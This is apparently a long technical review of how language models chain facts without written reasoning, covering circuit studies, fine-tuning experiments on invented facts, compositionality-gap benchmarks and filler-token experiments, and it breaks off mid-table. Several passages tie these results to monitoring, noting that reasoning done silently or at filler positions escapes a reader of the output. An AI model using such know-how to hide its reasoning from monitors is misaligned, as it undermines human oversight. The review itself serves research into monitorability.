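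A register token's node depends mostly on the token's position and is fixed before the model has read the goal, so the stored stretch is useful only if it happens to overlap with the path. When Brinkmann and colleagues replaced the register tokens' contents after layer 4, predictions did not change for paths of up to four edges and hardly changed for five. They changed substantially for longer paths, so the stored stretches influence the answer.

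The second method is a heuristic that favours children of the current node that are not leaves. The heads in the last two layers attend to every edge except those that start at the current node. Each edge they attend to raises the score of its parent and lowers that of its child. For most nodes in the middle of the tree, the two effects roughly cancel, but leaves on other branches only have their scores lowered. The current node's children avoid this reduction because the heads don't attend to the edges leading to them, and those with children of their own also have their scores raised. This is a good guess when the goal is far away, because a leaf cannot lead to it.

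This heuristic resembles the guessing stage in the small network of Guo and colleagues. Both add and subtract scores according to which side of a pair a token appears on, and neither determines which chain leads to the answer. A search replaced this method during training in Guo and colleagues' network, while the other network still uses it as a fallback for paths that are too long.

### Moving a pointer

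Both circuits use the last position as a pointer. It holds the entity reached so far, which determines where the next layer attends. The value-output matrices only have to copy. In the hand-built filter circuit, by contrast, the last position receives all of Ada's answers at once, and the heads subtract the wrong ones.

Because each fact in the prompt has its own position, a head can return a different answer by attending to a different position. It can't do this when all the answers are in Ada's vector.

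The two designs should also fail differently. If the deletion is incomplete, other answers about Ada remain, such as her boss. If the pointer spreads its attention too widely, it brings in the ends of other people's chains, as in the distraction failure.

The task these trained circuits perform is easier than answering most real questions, though, because their prompts contain only one kind of link. If a prompt gives both Carl's mother and Carl's boss, two tokens will have a record of "Carl", and the head must also use the relation to choose between them. The distractors in Guo and colleagues' experiments don't test this because they share no entities with the relevant chain. *CRiT-QA* (2026), a benchmark of multi-hop questions over invented facts, includes harder distractors. For a chain of $N$ hops, it adds $N$ false chains, each of which branches off from the correct chain at a different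 hop. A model that follows the first link correctly can still choose the wrong link at the second hop.

### Seven sentences about birth years

In *Physics of Language Models*, Part 4.2, Allen-Zhu (2025) tested whether ordinary pretraining produces a reliable pointer, using models trained from scratch. The prompt gives three people's birth years, then states that each of three other people was born in the same year as one of the first three. The question at the end is when one of the second three was born. Guessing among the three years would be right 33.3% of the time.

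The models had 1.3, 3 or 8 billion parameters and trained on one trillion tokens (two trillion for some of the smallest) of filtered and partly rewritten web text. They included Llama-style transformers, Mamba2, and improved versions of gated linear attention and Gated DeltaNet. The last three are linear models, which use a fixed-size memory instead of attending to all earlier tokens. Allen-Zhu trained each architecture with and without "Canon layers", which mix each token's vector with those of the three tokens before it.

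He also ran a one-hop test that gives five people's birth years and asks for one of them. In some versions of both tests, unrelated Wikipedia text separates the statements.

| Test and models | Guessing rate | No extra text | 500 extra tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hop, transformers | 20% | 99.1–100% | 99.5–100% |
| One hop, linear models | 20% | 99.1–100% | 72–98% |
| Two hops, 8B transformers | 33.3% | about 50% | most of the advantage disappears |
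| Two hops, all other models | 33.3% | within 5 points of guessing | almost all still near guessing |

The one-hop results show that the models can find a stated birth year in a short prompt. The models fail when they must first follow a link to the right person. Lack of memory is not a plausible cause, since the prompt has only about 100 tokens and transformers can attend to all of them.

The order of the facts should help. When the model reads that Dan was born in the same year as Bea, it has already read Bea's birth year. It could look up the year then and store it with the fact about Dan, so that the question about Dan would need only one more lookup. In principle, the models could use either this method or a sequential query.

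The 8B transformers' score of 50% is hard to interpret because at least two behaviors would produce it. A model could follow the link on a quarter of the questions and guess among the three years on the rest, or it could always rule out one wrong year and guess between the other two.

Changing the wording, the answer format or the kind of fact did not change the overall result. Using hybrid models that combine attention with linear layers did not change it either, although Allen-Zhu reports only that none of them became reliable and does not give their scores.

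His explanation is that a network may not learn a computation even if it can represent it, and that ordinary web text does too little to teach this one. He recommends adding simple two-hop examples early in pretraining. In his earlier synthetic experiments, transformers with fewer than 100 million parameters learned multi-hop retrieval when examples of it appeared throughout the training data. This supports the explanation, but a direct test would add such examples to the trillion-token training data and compare the results.

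### Why other models succeed

Llama 2 7B's recovery after fine-tuning fits the idea that pretrained models can learn from suitable examples but lack them. It fits less well with another of Allen-Zhu's claims, that a skill missing after pretraining is hard to add later. He bases that claim on experiments with other skills, such as correcting errors in mathematics. Llama 2 may have had part of the circuit before fine-tuning, or it may have learned only to handle Guo and colleagues' sentence patterns. Allen-Zhu released his transformer models, so researchers could fine-tune the 8B ones on chains of invented facts and then give them the birth-year test.

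More pretraining may also help. Llama 3.1 8B, which handled several distractors better than Llama 2 did, was trained on about 15 times as many tokens as Allen-Zhu's 8B models. But the two tests use different prompts, and the training data differed in content as well as quantity.

Commercial models have usually had further training, and researchers often test them under easier conditions. In *Benchmarking and Understanding Compositional Relational Reasoning of LLMs*, Ni, Xiao and colleagues (2025) gave every model one worked example before each question, while Allen-Zhu gave none. Some of Ni and Xiao's questions combine a fact from the prompt with stored knowledge. For instance, the model reads that John has an apple and Mary has a dog, and must complete "So Mary has a kind of" with "animal".

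GPT-4, a model from 2023, had the highest average accuracy of the ten models tested, at 71.5%. This average includes yes-or-no questions, where guessing would be right half the time. Every model scored below 40% on the hardest written-answer questions, which combined two relations with a negation. These results are too old to show how well current commercial models do.

Ni and colleagues also traced how Vicuna-33B, an open model, answers such questions. Some heads bring information about the dog to "Mary" in the final sentence, and others carry it on to the last position. That information helps a later head attend to "dog" in the original statement and retrieve "animal". The model seems to use something like a pointer and to do part of the search at the name instead of the last position. Other heads carry signals from the worked example to the new question, which may partly explain why examples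 help. Ni and colleagues traced only eight tasks, all of which the model already did well, and they chose by hand whether to follow each head's query, key or value, so the circuit may be incomplete.

Models that can write out their reasoning avoid much of the difficulty, because each step becomes a one-hop lookup. Even the smallest of Allen-Zhu's models did such lookups almost perfectly when the prompt contained no extra text.

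## Composing facts learned in separate documents

To combine two facts it learned in training rather than read in the prompt, a model must have stored them in a form that lets one lead to the other. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) tested this in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* by fine-tuning pretrained models on invented facts, so the models could not have memorised the answers from pretraining text. The models learned both facts in each pair and could combine them when they wrote out their reasoning, but they did no better than chance when they had to answer immediately.

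### Two invented facts

Balesni and colleagues made up 693 pairs of linked facts, such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing", and put the two facts of each pair in separate training documents, with 30 different wordings. For 450 of the pairs, the training data also included a two-hop question, such as where Russ's spouse was born, answered both directly and step by step, to encourage the model to chain facts. For the other 243, the model saw only the separate facts and was tested on the two-hop questions.

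The four models, Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o, all answered the single-fact questions well. They also answered the two-hop questions well when they wrote out the steps, but were at chance when they answered directly.

Accuracy alone could hide partial success, such as the right city rising from hundredth to tenth in the model's ranking of answers. Balesni and colleagues therefore also measured the loss for the two open models, which falls as the right answer becomes more probable. Throughout training, the loss was almost the same for the right city as for a city chosen at random from another test question.

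Other arrangements of the facts gave better results.

| Source of the two facts | Direct answers |
|---|---|
| Both invented, in separate documents | chance |
| Both invented, in the same training document | above chance |
| Both invented, in the prompt among ten other chains | above chance |
| First invented, second known from pretraining | about 20% correct |

The same-document result is weak evidence of chaining. If "Russ", "Hay" and "Showing" appear in one document, the model learns to predict "Showing" after "Russ" and can later use that direct link instead of chaining the facts. Balesni and colleagues suggest this explanation themselves.

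The mixed case, which combines a fact from fine-tuning with one from pretraining, is more informative. Balesni and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on 17 sets of about 20 facts each, such as fictional people's favourite programming languages, and then asked questions such as who created a given person's favourite language. Pretraining cannot have linked a fictional person to the creator of Scala. The model recalled over 99% of the new facts and about 65% of the real ones, but it answered only 20% of the two-hop questions, a little under a third of those it could have answered by combining the facts it recalled.

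### How the claim narrowed

Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) did not include the mixed experiment in the first version of the paper, titled *The Two-Hop Curse*. They concluded that language models lack a general ability to chain facts without writing out the intermediate steps, and compared the failure to the reversal curse, in which a model trained on "A is B" does not learn "B is A". Nine well-known models also failed completely on more than half the categories of real-world questions when they had to answer directly. Balesni and colleagues suspected that the successes came from facts that had appeared together in pretraining text.

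That suspicion can't explain the mixed result, so the current version still reports the failure for two invented facts but drops the general claim. The change matters for AI safety because a model that could not chain facts without writing out the steps would have to write down any complicated plan, and a monitor could read it. The current version warns that two-hop questions are a poor basis for such a conclusion and recommends testing monitors on agents doing realistic tasks.

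### Two repairs that failed

Balesni and colleagues first tried to make the model store the first fact in an earlier layer than the second, though they doubted that the wrong order was the only problem. If facts were stored in random layers, they would be in the right order about half the time, and accuracy should be around 50% instead of at chance. The researchers trained Llama 3 8B on the first facts, updating only layers 0–12, then on the second facts, updating only layers 12–24, and then on two-hop questions, updating all layers. The loss on the test questions fell slightly but stayed close to chance level.

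The second repair trained the model to find the bridge entity by adding a loss on one vector, taken at layer 10 from the last token of the phrase that describes the bridge. For the phrase "Russ's spouse", where the bridge is Hay, one version of the loss pushed this vector to predict "Hay" through the logit lens, and another pushed it towards the input embedding of "Hay". The extra loss fell to zero on the training questions but stayed close to chance level on the test questions. The model had therefore not learned a general first hop, so we can't tell from this experiment whether one would have led to a second hop.

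### What long training adds

A transformer can learn to chain stored facts if its training data contains enough chains. Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, trained an eight-layer network from scratch on 40,000 random facts about 2,000 entities. In training, 5% of the facts appeared only on their own. The other 95% also appeared in two-hop questions, with 7.2 questions for every fact.

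After about 14,000 steps, the network had memorised its training data but had never answered more than 9.2% of new two-hop questions correctly. When training continued for about 50 times as long, accuracy on new combinations of facts from the 95% approached 100%, a delayed improvement known as grokking. Accuracy on questions that combined set-aside facts was still zero after two million steps.

Wang and colleagues used the logit lens and activation patching to track how the network changed during training. In the finished circuit, the first five layers find the bridge entity at the position of the first relation, and the remaining layers combine it with the second relation to find the answer. The bridge entity was already easy to decode when performance began to improve, but its effect on the answer grew during the improvement, so the extended training mainly added the second hop.

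Wang and colleagues explain this by counting what the network has to store. If it memorises everything, it stores one item for each fact and one for each two-hop question, which comes to 8.2 items per fact when there are 7.2 questions per fact. If it chains facts, it stores at most two copies of each fact. Training with weight decay, which penalises large weights, gradually favours the solution that stores less. Consistent with this explanation, the network learned faster when there were more questions per fact. At 18 questions per fact, it answered 96.7% of new questions before it had finished memorising the training questions. Adding entities without changing the ratio did not have this effect.

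The same count may explain why fine-tuning put little pressure on Balesni and colleagues' models to learn a general method. Each of their 450 training chains contained two facts and one two-hop question, so memorising a chain meant storing three items. A chaining circuit would also have to store three, the two facts and a second copy of the second fact. Their test chains also resemble the set-aside facts, on which even the grokked network failed.

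Models need many more composed examples to learn longer chains. Yao and colleagues found that the training data required grows exponentially with the number of hops, and that this requirement can be reduced but not removed.

### Learning each fact twice

According to Wang and colleagues, the network could not compose the set-aside facts because its upper layers store only facts that served as a second hop in training. It could use set-aside facts to compare two entities, for example by age, presumably because neither lookup depends on the other's result.

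Johnston and colleagues tested the idea of duplicate storage by estimating how many bits a network would need. Earlier work had found that fully trained transformers store about two bits per parameter. The fictional people in their data had 17 relations to other people, so a network might answer two-hop questions in three ways.

- It could memorise every two-hop answer, which takes about 17 times as much space as the single facts.
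- It could keep one table of facts for the first hop and another for the second, which takes twice the space.
- It could use one table for both hops.

They trained models with 250,000 to 15 million parameters on 1,000 to 250,000 people and calculated how much information each model must contain under each assumption. The assumption of two tables fitted the limit of two bits per parameter much better than the alternatives. The limit is uncertain, though, because their models stored only about 1.6 bits per parameter when learning single facts.

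Their held-out questions provide evidence that does not depend on this limit. They removed certain people, relations or facts from the two-hop training questions but kept the corresponding single facts. A network with one table could still use those facts in either position, while a network with two tables could use a fact only in positions where it had appeared in training. The results matched the two-table prediction in every case.

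Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, found that the requirement is stricter for the second fact. They used nearly the same setup as Wang and colleagues, with 273,600 two-hop training questions, and tested all four combinations of set-aside facts and facts that had appeared in training chains. When the second fact had appeared in training chains, the network eventually improved on new questions, even if the first fact was set aside. When the second fact was set aside, accuracy stayed near chance, whether or not the first fact had appeared in training chains.

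This fits the mixed experiment, where the new fact always came first and the second fact was real. The later layers may have held a usable copy of the second fact, because during pretraining a model often has to use what it knows about Scala without seeing the name.

To find out why a new first fact can work, Zhang and colleagues replaced the bridge entity's vector in a two-hop question with a vector for the same entity from another fact. In our example, they would take Carl's vector from a prompt about Bea's boss and use it in the question about Ada's spouse. Early in training, the replacement usually made the answer wrong. Later, the network learned to represent the bridge entity in much the same way whichever fact led to it, so the replacement worked, first with vectors from familiar facts and then with vectors from set-aside facts. Accuracy on the corresponding test questions rose at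 about the same times.

### Why the right layer is not enough

The failure on held-out second facts comes from how the network learns single facts. Given "Carl's mother", it can find Dora in the lower layers, so the upper layers only have to turn that result into an output. They are not trained to find Carl's mother from an internal vector for Carl.

Zhang and colleagues support this account by showing that a linear map can predict the final vector almost perfectly from the layer-5 vector on single-fact questions, but not on two-hop questions. This test is weak because the upper layers have little left to do once the network has found the answer, whatever else they can do. A training experiment gives better evidence. They trained only the upper layers of the finished network on the set-aside facts, using internal vectors as input instead of words. Accuracy rose substantially on the combinations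 that had failed, even though this training included no two-hop questions.

This may also explain why forcing facts into the right layers did not help Llama 3. When Balesni and colleagues trained layers 12–24 on Hay's birthplace, the input contained the word "Hay". Those layers may have learned to respond to the vectors that this word produces rather than the vector that forms at "Russ's spouse". A second copy of a fact helps only if the network can look it up with the vector that the first hop produces.

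### A bridge from output to input

Balesni and colleagues had proposed a similar mismatch. When a model learns that Russ's spouse is Hay, "Hay" is an output, and the model needs a vector that gives this word a high score. When it learns where Hay was born, "Hay" is an input, and the model needs a vector that leads to a birthplace. Learning the two facts separately doesn't require these vectors to be alike.

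In *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, Lin, Chen and Xu (2025) trained small transformers from scratch on single facts only. To check for the mismatch, they took the vector that the network produced for a prompt like "Ada's spouse" and inserted it in place of "Carl" in "Carl's mother". The network could not find Dora. They then added training examples that required the network to output the same bridge entity it was given, such as "Carl" for "Carl". With this identity bridge, the network could answer two-hop questions although it had never trained on one. When they removed or corrupted some of the identity examples, accuracy closely followed the share that remained intact.

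They explain the effect with a simplified model that adds up one row of scores for each word in the question:

$$f(X) = \sum_{t} W_{x_t}.$$

Here $W_{x_t}$ contains the scores that word $x_t$ gives to all possible answers. The identity example and the fact about Carl's mother together give Carl's row high scores for both "Carl" and "Dora". Ada's row needs a high score for "Carl" because he is her spouse. Lin and colleagues show that gradient descent tends towards the matrix $W$ with the smallest nuclear norm (the sum of its singular values) that still separates right answers from wrong ones. Such a matrix reuses patterns across rows, so Ada's row comes to resemble Carl's and also has a high score for "Dora". In the simplest case, with one relation for each hop and many entities, they prove that such a matrix gives the right answer to every two-hop question if the training data includes identity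 examples, and to none if it doesn't.

The simplified model answers through a shortcut, a direct link from Ada to Dora created in training, and never looks up Carl. Because it only adds scores, it also ignores word order and would give the same answer for "Ada's spouse's mother" and "Ada's mother's spouse". The data did not expose this flaw because the two hops used different relations.

The shortcut works less well when there are several first relations. If Ada has a spouse, a boss and a teacher, her row can favour all three of their mothers, but the row for "spouse" is the same for every subject, so it can't single out the mother of Ada's spouse. The addition mechanism that Chughtai and colleagues found in pretrained models has the same limit. As the number of first relations grew from one to nine, accuracy fell in the simplified model, in GPT-2, and in networks built like Llama, Qwen3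 and Gemma.

Stronger weight decay or smaller starting weights restored much of the accuracy. Lin and colleagues also found that the vectors for prompts like "Ada's spouse" then moved closer to those for "Carl", which may mean these networks learned to chain the facts. Much of this evidence comes from two-dimensional plots of the vectors, which can distort distances. A patching test on these networks would give stronger evidence.

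Xu, Yan and Zhang (2026), in *Feature Resemblance*, reach a related result by treating two-hop questions as analogies. "Ada's spouse" and "Carl" lead to the same output, so the network gives them similar internal vectors, and what it learns about Carl then transfers to Ada. In their simplified one-layer model, the transfer works if the network learns this similarity before it learns who Carl's mother is, but fails if the order is reversed. Their second training phase adjusts only the final layer, which limits how far the network can reorganise its vectors, so the theory may overstate how much the order matters in ordinary training.

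The identity bridge does not fully explain the failure with invented facts. Lin and colleagues found that pretrained models can already repeat a given word, an ability the researchers treat as a form of identity bridge. Llama 3 can surely repeat "Hay", yet it could not chain the facts about him, so being able to copy a name is apparently not enough to connect what a model has learned about the person.

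### Writing the bridge as the model reads it

Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, looked for the mismatch in pretrained models. He changed single facts by fine-tuning and then asked two-hop questions that depended on them. For example, he taught a model that a person is now a citizen of Japan, then asked for the head of state of that person's country. The model already knew the bridge entity (Japan) and the second fact (its head of state). After ordinary fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen3-8B recalled the new facts 97–100% of the time but answered only 30% of the two-hop questions, compared with 51–54% of the same chains with the original facts.

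Shi then recorded the vector that the original model forms for "Japan" in the sentence "This is about Japan", and inserted it at the end of the phrase that describes the bridge. In a fill-in version of the questions, this raised accuracy from 21–28% to 54–55% in Qwen2.5, 35–45% in Llama 3 and 45–51% in Qwen3. Inserting the vector for the old country or an unrelated entity gave at most 20%. The second lookup therefore still worked but lacked a suitable vector for the bridge.

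His remedy trains the model to produce such a vector. For a description $d(s)$, such as "the country of citizenship of" followed by the person's name, and a new entity $o$, it adds the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{read}} = \frac{\lVert h_t(d(s)) - e_t(o)\rVert^2}{\lVert e_t(o)\rVert^2},$$

where $h_t(d(s))$ is the vector at the end of the description in layer $t$ and $e_t(o)$ is the original model's vector for the entity's name in that layer. A second term keeps the vectors for other people's countries in place. Accuracy on the two-hop questions rose to 62–71%, higher than the models had achieved with their original facts.

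The choice of target made a large difference. When Shi replaced the target with the vector that makes the model output the entity's name, accuracy was 22–23%. With the name's input vector, accuracy was 25–27%. These vectors are close to the two targets that Balesni and colleagues used, so their extra losses would probably have failed even if the losses had generalised to the test questions. The second hop seems to need the vector that forms in the middle layers after the model has read a name.

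On the mixed benchmark from Balesni and colleagues, Shi's method raised Llama 3's accuracy from 17% to 49%. Its accuracy was 67% when the question named the real entity directly, so the method closed most of the gap.

Shi also tested chains in which the first fact was old and the second was new, which Balesni and colleagues had not done. Ordinary fine-tuning did much better here, at 81–89%. The comparison is not quite fair, because each model had trained for 40 epochs on a single new fact, and the answer it was trained to produce was also the answer to these questions. A model trained this way tends to repeat that answer elsewhere too. These models kept only 26–42% of their correct answers to questions about other subjects with the same relation.

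Shi's method needs a bridge entity for which the model already has an established vector. An invented person such as Hay has none, and the fact about Hay's birthplace is also new. Shi did not test this case, so the original failure with two invented facts still has no demonstrated fix in a pretrained model.

### Using the same layers for both hops

If a network used the same layers twice, one copy of each fact could serve both hops. Zhang and colleagues built this kind of looped transformer by giving the top four layers of their network the same weights as the bottom four. The first pass produces a vector for Carl, and the second pass sends it through the weights that store the facts about him. This requires the vector to resemble the one that the word "Carl" produces at the start. The cosine similarity between the bridge entity's layer-5 vector and its layer-1 vector when it appears as an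 input word was 0.81 in the looped network, compared with about zero in the ordinary network.

The table gives the looped networks' accuracy on new two-hop questions. An ordinary network stayed near chance in the last two columns.

| Looped network and data | Both facts familiar | First set aside | Second set aside | Both set aside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-style, random facts | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.84 |
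| Llama-style, random facts | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.83 | 0.54 |
| GPT-style, Wikidata sentences | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Llama-style, Wikidata sentences | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.74 | 0.62 |

The looped networks still trained on many two-hop questions, so they did not learn to chain from single facts alone. After that training, though, they could often use a fact that had never appeared in a chain. Llama 3 and GPT-4o lacked this ability in the experiment with invented facts, but the looped networks were small and learned only this task. Zhang and colleagues also used only two passes, and a three-hop question might need a third.

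## How often current models answer multi-hop questions without written reasoning

The failures with invented facts don't show how often models can chain facts they have known since pretraining. To measure this fairly, researchers have to check separately that the model knows each fact, because otherwise a wrong answer may only mean that it doesn't know one of them. They also have to stop the model from writing out steps and exclude shortcuts from the subject to the answer. Invented facts rule out memorised answers, as Balesni and colleagues point out, but with real facts researchers have to rule them out through their choice of questions.

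### The compositionality gap

The first widely used measure comes from Press and colleagues (2022), who asked GPT-3 models two-hop questions about celebrities and encyclopedic facts. They defined the compositionality gap as the share of two-hop questions that a model gets wrong although it knows both facts:

$$\text{gap} = 1 - P(\text{two-hop answer right} \mid \text{both single facts right}).$$

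A model that knows both facts behind each of 100 questions but answers only 60 correctly has a gap of 40%. The gap did not shrink as GPT-3 models grew. *Multi-Step Reasoning with Large Language Models, a Survey* (2024) concludes that the larger models recalled more facts but were no better at combining them.

That conclusion doesn't hold for later models. Khandelwal and Pavlick measured the gap on four tasks with 100 examples each. Two tasks use stored facts, such as the capital of the country where a park is located. Another asks for the Spanish translation of a word's antonym, and the fourth asks for a simple calculation.

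| Models compared | Gap |
|---|---|
| Llama 3, from 1 to 405 billion parameters | 72% → 39% |
| OLMo 2, from 1 to 32 billion parameters | 74% → 49% |
| DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1, which reasons in text first | 41% → 31% |
| GPT-4o → o4-mini, which reasons in text first | 49% → 18% |

The benefit of size levelled off, with no improvement between the Llama 3 models with 70 and 405 billion parameters. The two reasoning models could use up to 2,000 tokens before answering, so their smaller gaps are not evidence of latent reasoning. The test probably measures more than composition, because these models still had gaps, and a model that can write out the steps should rarely fail when it knows both facts. One likely reason is that the prompt in the main tests contained ten input-output pairs and no instructions, so the model also had to work out the task.

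Shortcuts make the gap look smaller, because a memorised answer counts as a success. Khandelwal and Pavlick found only a weak relation between a model's accuracy on a task and how clearly the logit lens showed the intermediate result ($r^2 = 0.22$ for the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model). For example, given a film's title, that model could produce the director's birth year even when the logit lens showed no trace of the director.

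### Screening questions for shortcuts

In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024) tried to remove cases where a model could reach the answer by a shortcut. One of their questions is which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The bridge entity is 1984 and the answer is the United States. But a model could give that answer because she is American, or because the country has hosted the Games several times.

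They therefore excluded questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together in training text. This screen can only be approximate, because most developers do not publish their training data. They also removed questions where a model could guess the answer from its frequency or from only part of the question. They then measured how often a model that knew both facts answered the remaining two-hop questions correctly. This rate is one minus the compositionality gap.

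Accuracy depended heavily on the type of bridge entity. The best models answered about 80% of the questions correctly when this entity was a country, but only about 5% when it was a year. They did much better when they could write out their reasoning. Yang, Kassner and colleagues also found that models formed an internal representation of the bridge entity more often for the types of question they answered well.

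An average over all question types can therefore depend more on the mix of questions than on the model. Countries may be easier partly because a person's name often suggests a nationality, so the first hop needs less precise recall than it does for a birth year. Training may also have given the later layers more examples of looking up facts about countries, since text about a place often discusses its capital or government without repeating its name.

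### Numbers as bridge entities

In a January 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, Ryan Greenblatt tested newer models on two-hop and three-hop questions that link familiar real-world facts through numbers. One two-hop question asks which element's atomic number equals Nikola Tesla's age at death. Tesla died at 86, so the answer is radon. A three-hop question adds another link.

Writers have little reason to mention Tesla and radon together, because only a numerical coincidence connects them. The model is therefore unlikely to have memorised the answer or learned a general association between the two. It could still guess an element whose atomic number is a common age at death, but that guess would rarely be right.

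Google's Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of the two-hop questions and 34% of the three-hop questions correctly. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 scored 31% and 7%. The prompts listed the numbers from 1 to 300 after the question, which improved the scores. Without this list, Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on three-hop questions was 18%.

The Gemini scores are open to doubt because users cannot switch off that model's reasoning, according to Redwood Research's *Measuring no-CoT math time horizon*. To test it without written steps, researchers have to get it to answer immediately and rely on the service to report any reasoning it still did.

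### Open models on chains of known facts

In *ImplicitHop*, Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026) tested longer chains with reasoning switched off. They built chains of up to six hops from Wikidata, using 30 single-answer relations, such as a film's director or a person's father. They kept 200 chains of each length and tested each model only on chains for which it knew every fact. To limit shortcuts, they dropped any chain in which Wikidata directly linked two entities that were not neighbours in the chain. This screen is weaker than one based on text, because two entities can appear together in many articles without a Wikidata link.

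For comparison, they also put the facts in the prompt under invented names, along with 16 other chains that used the same relations. The table gives the range for three open models (DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron).

| Source of the facts | Two hops | Six hops |
|---|---|---|
| Memory only | 37–64% | 2–6% |
| Prompt only, invented names | 100% | 4–29% |
| Prompt and memory, real names | – | 36–71% |

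No model answered more than 12% of four-hop questions correctly when it had to recall the facts from memory. With the facts in the prompt, all three models answered at least 94% of three-hop questions correctly. Much smaller models scored close to chance on Allen-Zhu's two-hop birth-year test, but that failure does not extend to every kind of model or prompt.

The high scores with real names are harder to interpret. Detkov and colleagues suggest that the models combine what they read with what they remember. Real names also let the models guess by association, which the invented names prevented.

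Models also sometimes failed to combine facts given in the prompt. In another test, Detkov and colleagues listed the connections in a random network of 50–60 points and asked for any point exactly two steps from a given one. The three models named a direct neighbour 99–100% of the time but a point two steps away only 9–40% of the time. Each point had three connections on average, so a random guess would be right about 14% of the time. The connections have no relation names and run in both directions, so the model has to choose among several routes and avoid points that are only one step away.

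### What two-hop accuracy predicts for three hops

A simple calculation shows how accuracy should fall if errors are independent. Suppose that the model never fails to recall a single fact, but that each link between two facts succeeds with probability $c$. A two-hop question has one link and a three-hop question has two, so

$$A_2 = c, \qquad A_3 = c^2 = A_2^2.$$

Alternatively, every hop, including the first, might succeed with probability $h$. Then $A_2 = h^2$ and $A_3 = h^3 = A_2^{3/2}$. The table applies both versions to Greenblatt's scores.

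| Model | Two hops, measured | Three hops, independent links | Three hops, independent hops | Three hops, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 36% | 46% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 10% | 17% | 7% |

The measured scores are close to the first prediction and well below the second. This suggests that the models recall facts reliably and fail only at linking them, but only if all questions are equally hard, as the calculation assumes. If the links always worked for half the questions and never for the other half, accuracy would be 50% for both two and three hops, whereas the first formula predicts 25% for three. A shortage of layers would instead push three-hop accuracy below the prediction, because the third hop would fail more often than the second. If a model has both problems, they can cancel out and give a score that looks like independent errors.

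A mismatch is just as ambiguous. The best two-hop score from memory in *ImplicitHop* was 64%, which predicts 26% for four hops if links fail independently. No model exceeded 12% on four hops. When the facts were in the prompt, Kimi's accuracy was 99% for three hops, 81% for four, 58% for five and 29% for six. The chance of getting one more hop right therefore fell from 82% to 72% and then to 50%. We would expect this if the network were running out of layers. However, the other chains in the prompt presumably get longer too, so the model has to search more facts for every hop. It could equally be losing track of a longer question.

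High accuracy on well-screened questions is good evidence that a model combines facts within a forward pass. But we can't tell from accuracy whether attention heads retrieve Dora using Carl as a query, an MLP looks her up from Carl's vector, or a filter selects her from a set of stored answers.

### Why extra tokens help

The counting tokens in Greenblatt's prompts are filler, meaning tokens with no useful content between the question and the answer. Language models from 2023 gained nothing when researchers replaced their written reasoning with dots. Greenblatt found that recent models do benefit from filler, without special training. Repeating the question helps in a similar way.

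This is surprising because filler gives the network more positions to compute in parallel but no more layers. Repeating the question also helps because, when relation words come before the name, the model can attend from their second copy back to the name in the first.

*Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) examines what two large open models compute at filler positions, which contain dots, counting sequences or the alphabet.

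| Task | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|
| Add a given number to a recalled one | 54% → 72% | – |
| Add two recalled numbers | 21% → 24% | 27% → 36% |
| Give a letter of a recalled name | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% |
| Solve a chain of equations in the prompt | 31% → 61% | 18% → 36% |

Filler before the question did not help, and scrambled sequences helped less than ordered ones. Another large model, Qwen 3 480B, improved slightly on the letter task but not on addition.

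Unlike the question about Ada, none of these tasks chains two stored facts about people or places. The letter task comes closest. In one example, the model has to give the last letter of the capital of the Indian state of Haryana, so the second hop is spelling.

When filler was present, the last position attended less to the question and more to the filler, which in turn attended to the question. In DeepSeek V3, attention from the last position to the question peaked at 15.8% without filler and fell to 3–4% at the same layer with filler. The filler positions therefore function differently from an attention sink.

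Brauer and colleagues used the logit lens to read the intermediate results. When DeepSeek V3 added two recalled numbers correctly, the first number was readable early in the filler, the second later, and their sum in the last layers just before the answer. When it answered wrongly, both numbers were usually still readable but the sum was missing. On these questions, the model seems to have recalled the facts but failed to combine them.

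To check that the model uses this information, they saved the keys and values that attention had computed at the filler positions for one question and inserted them into the run for a second question, which added the same number to a different recalled fact. With 100 dots, the first question's answer rose from about 96th place to 11th in the model's ranking and became the output 13% of the time. The filler's contents therefore affect the answer, but the low rate suggests that the model doesn't rely on them alone, since the answer position can still attend to the second question.

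For the chain of equations, the intermediate results appeared across the layers in the same order with and without filler, but filler spread them over more positions. When the model wrote out its reasoning, each result appeared just before the model wrote it. Filler seems to give an ordinary forward pass more positions to work with, which is consistent with it adding no layers. Brauer and colleagues treat this as a visual comparison on a single task, and they do not know which attention heads carry the information.

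Filler tokens matter mainly for monitoring, because someone who reads only dots learns nothing about the computation behind the answer. But when Brauer and colleagues gave another language model a list of the words most strongly represented at the filler positions, it identified the intermediate results in 82–94% of cases, depending on the task. The researchers chose tasks with simple intermediate results, and nothing in the setup encouraged the models to hide their computation.

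### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and early tests suggest a large improvement. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* (2026) reports perfect accuracy on 1,000 lookup questions with up to ten hops, compared with 63% for GPT-5.5, so the test can no longer show where Astra's limit is. Adding 500 counting tokens as filler raised Astra's accuracy on competition mathematics by about 12 percentage points.

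For *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, Subramani (2026) wrote 24 new questions and used them to compare Astra with OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. He ran each question at least 20 times per model, and OpenAI's interface reported no reasoning tokens in any run. In four of the questions, the model must find the airport that serves a certain city, identify the inventor it is named after, count the letters in the inventor's surname, and name the element with that atomic number. These four questions differ only in how they describe the city.

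| How the question identifies the city | Astra | Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
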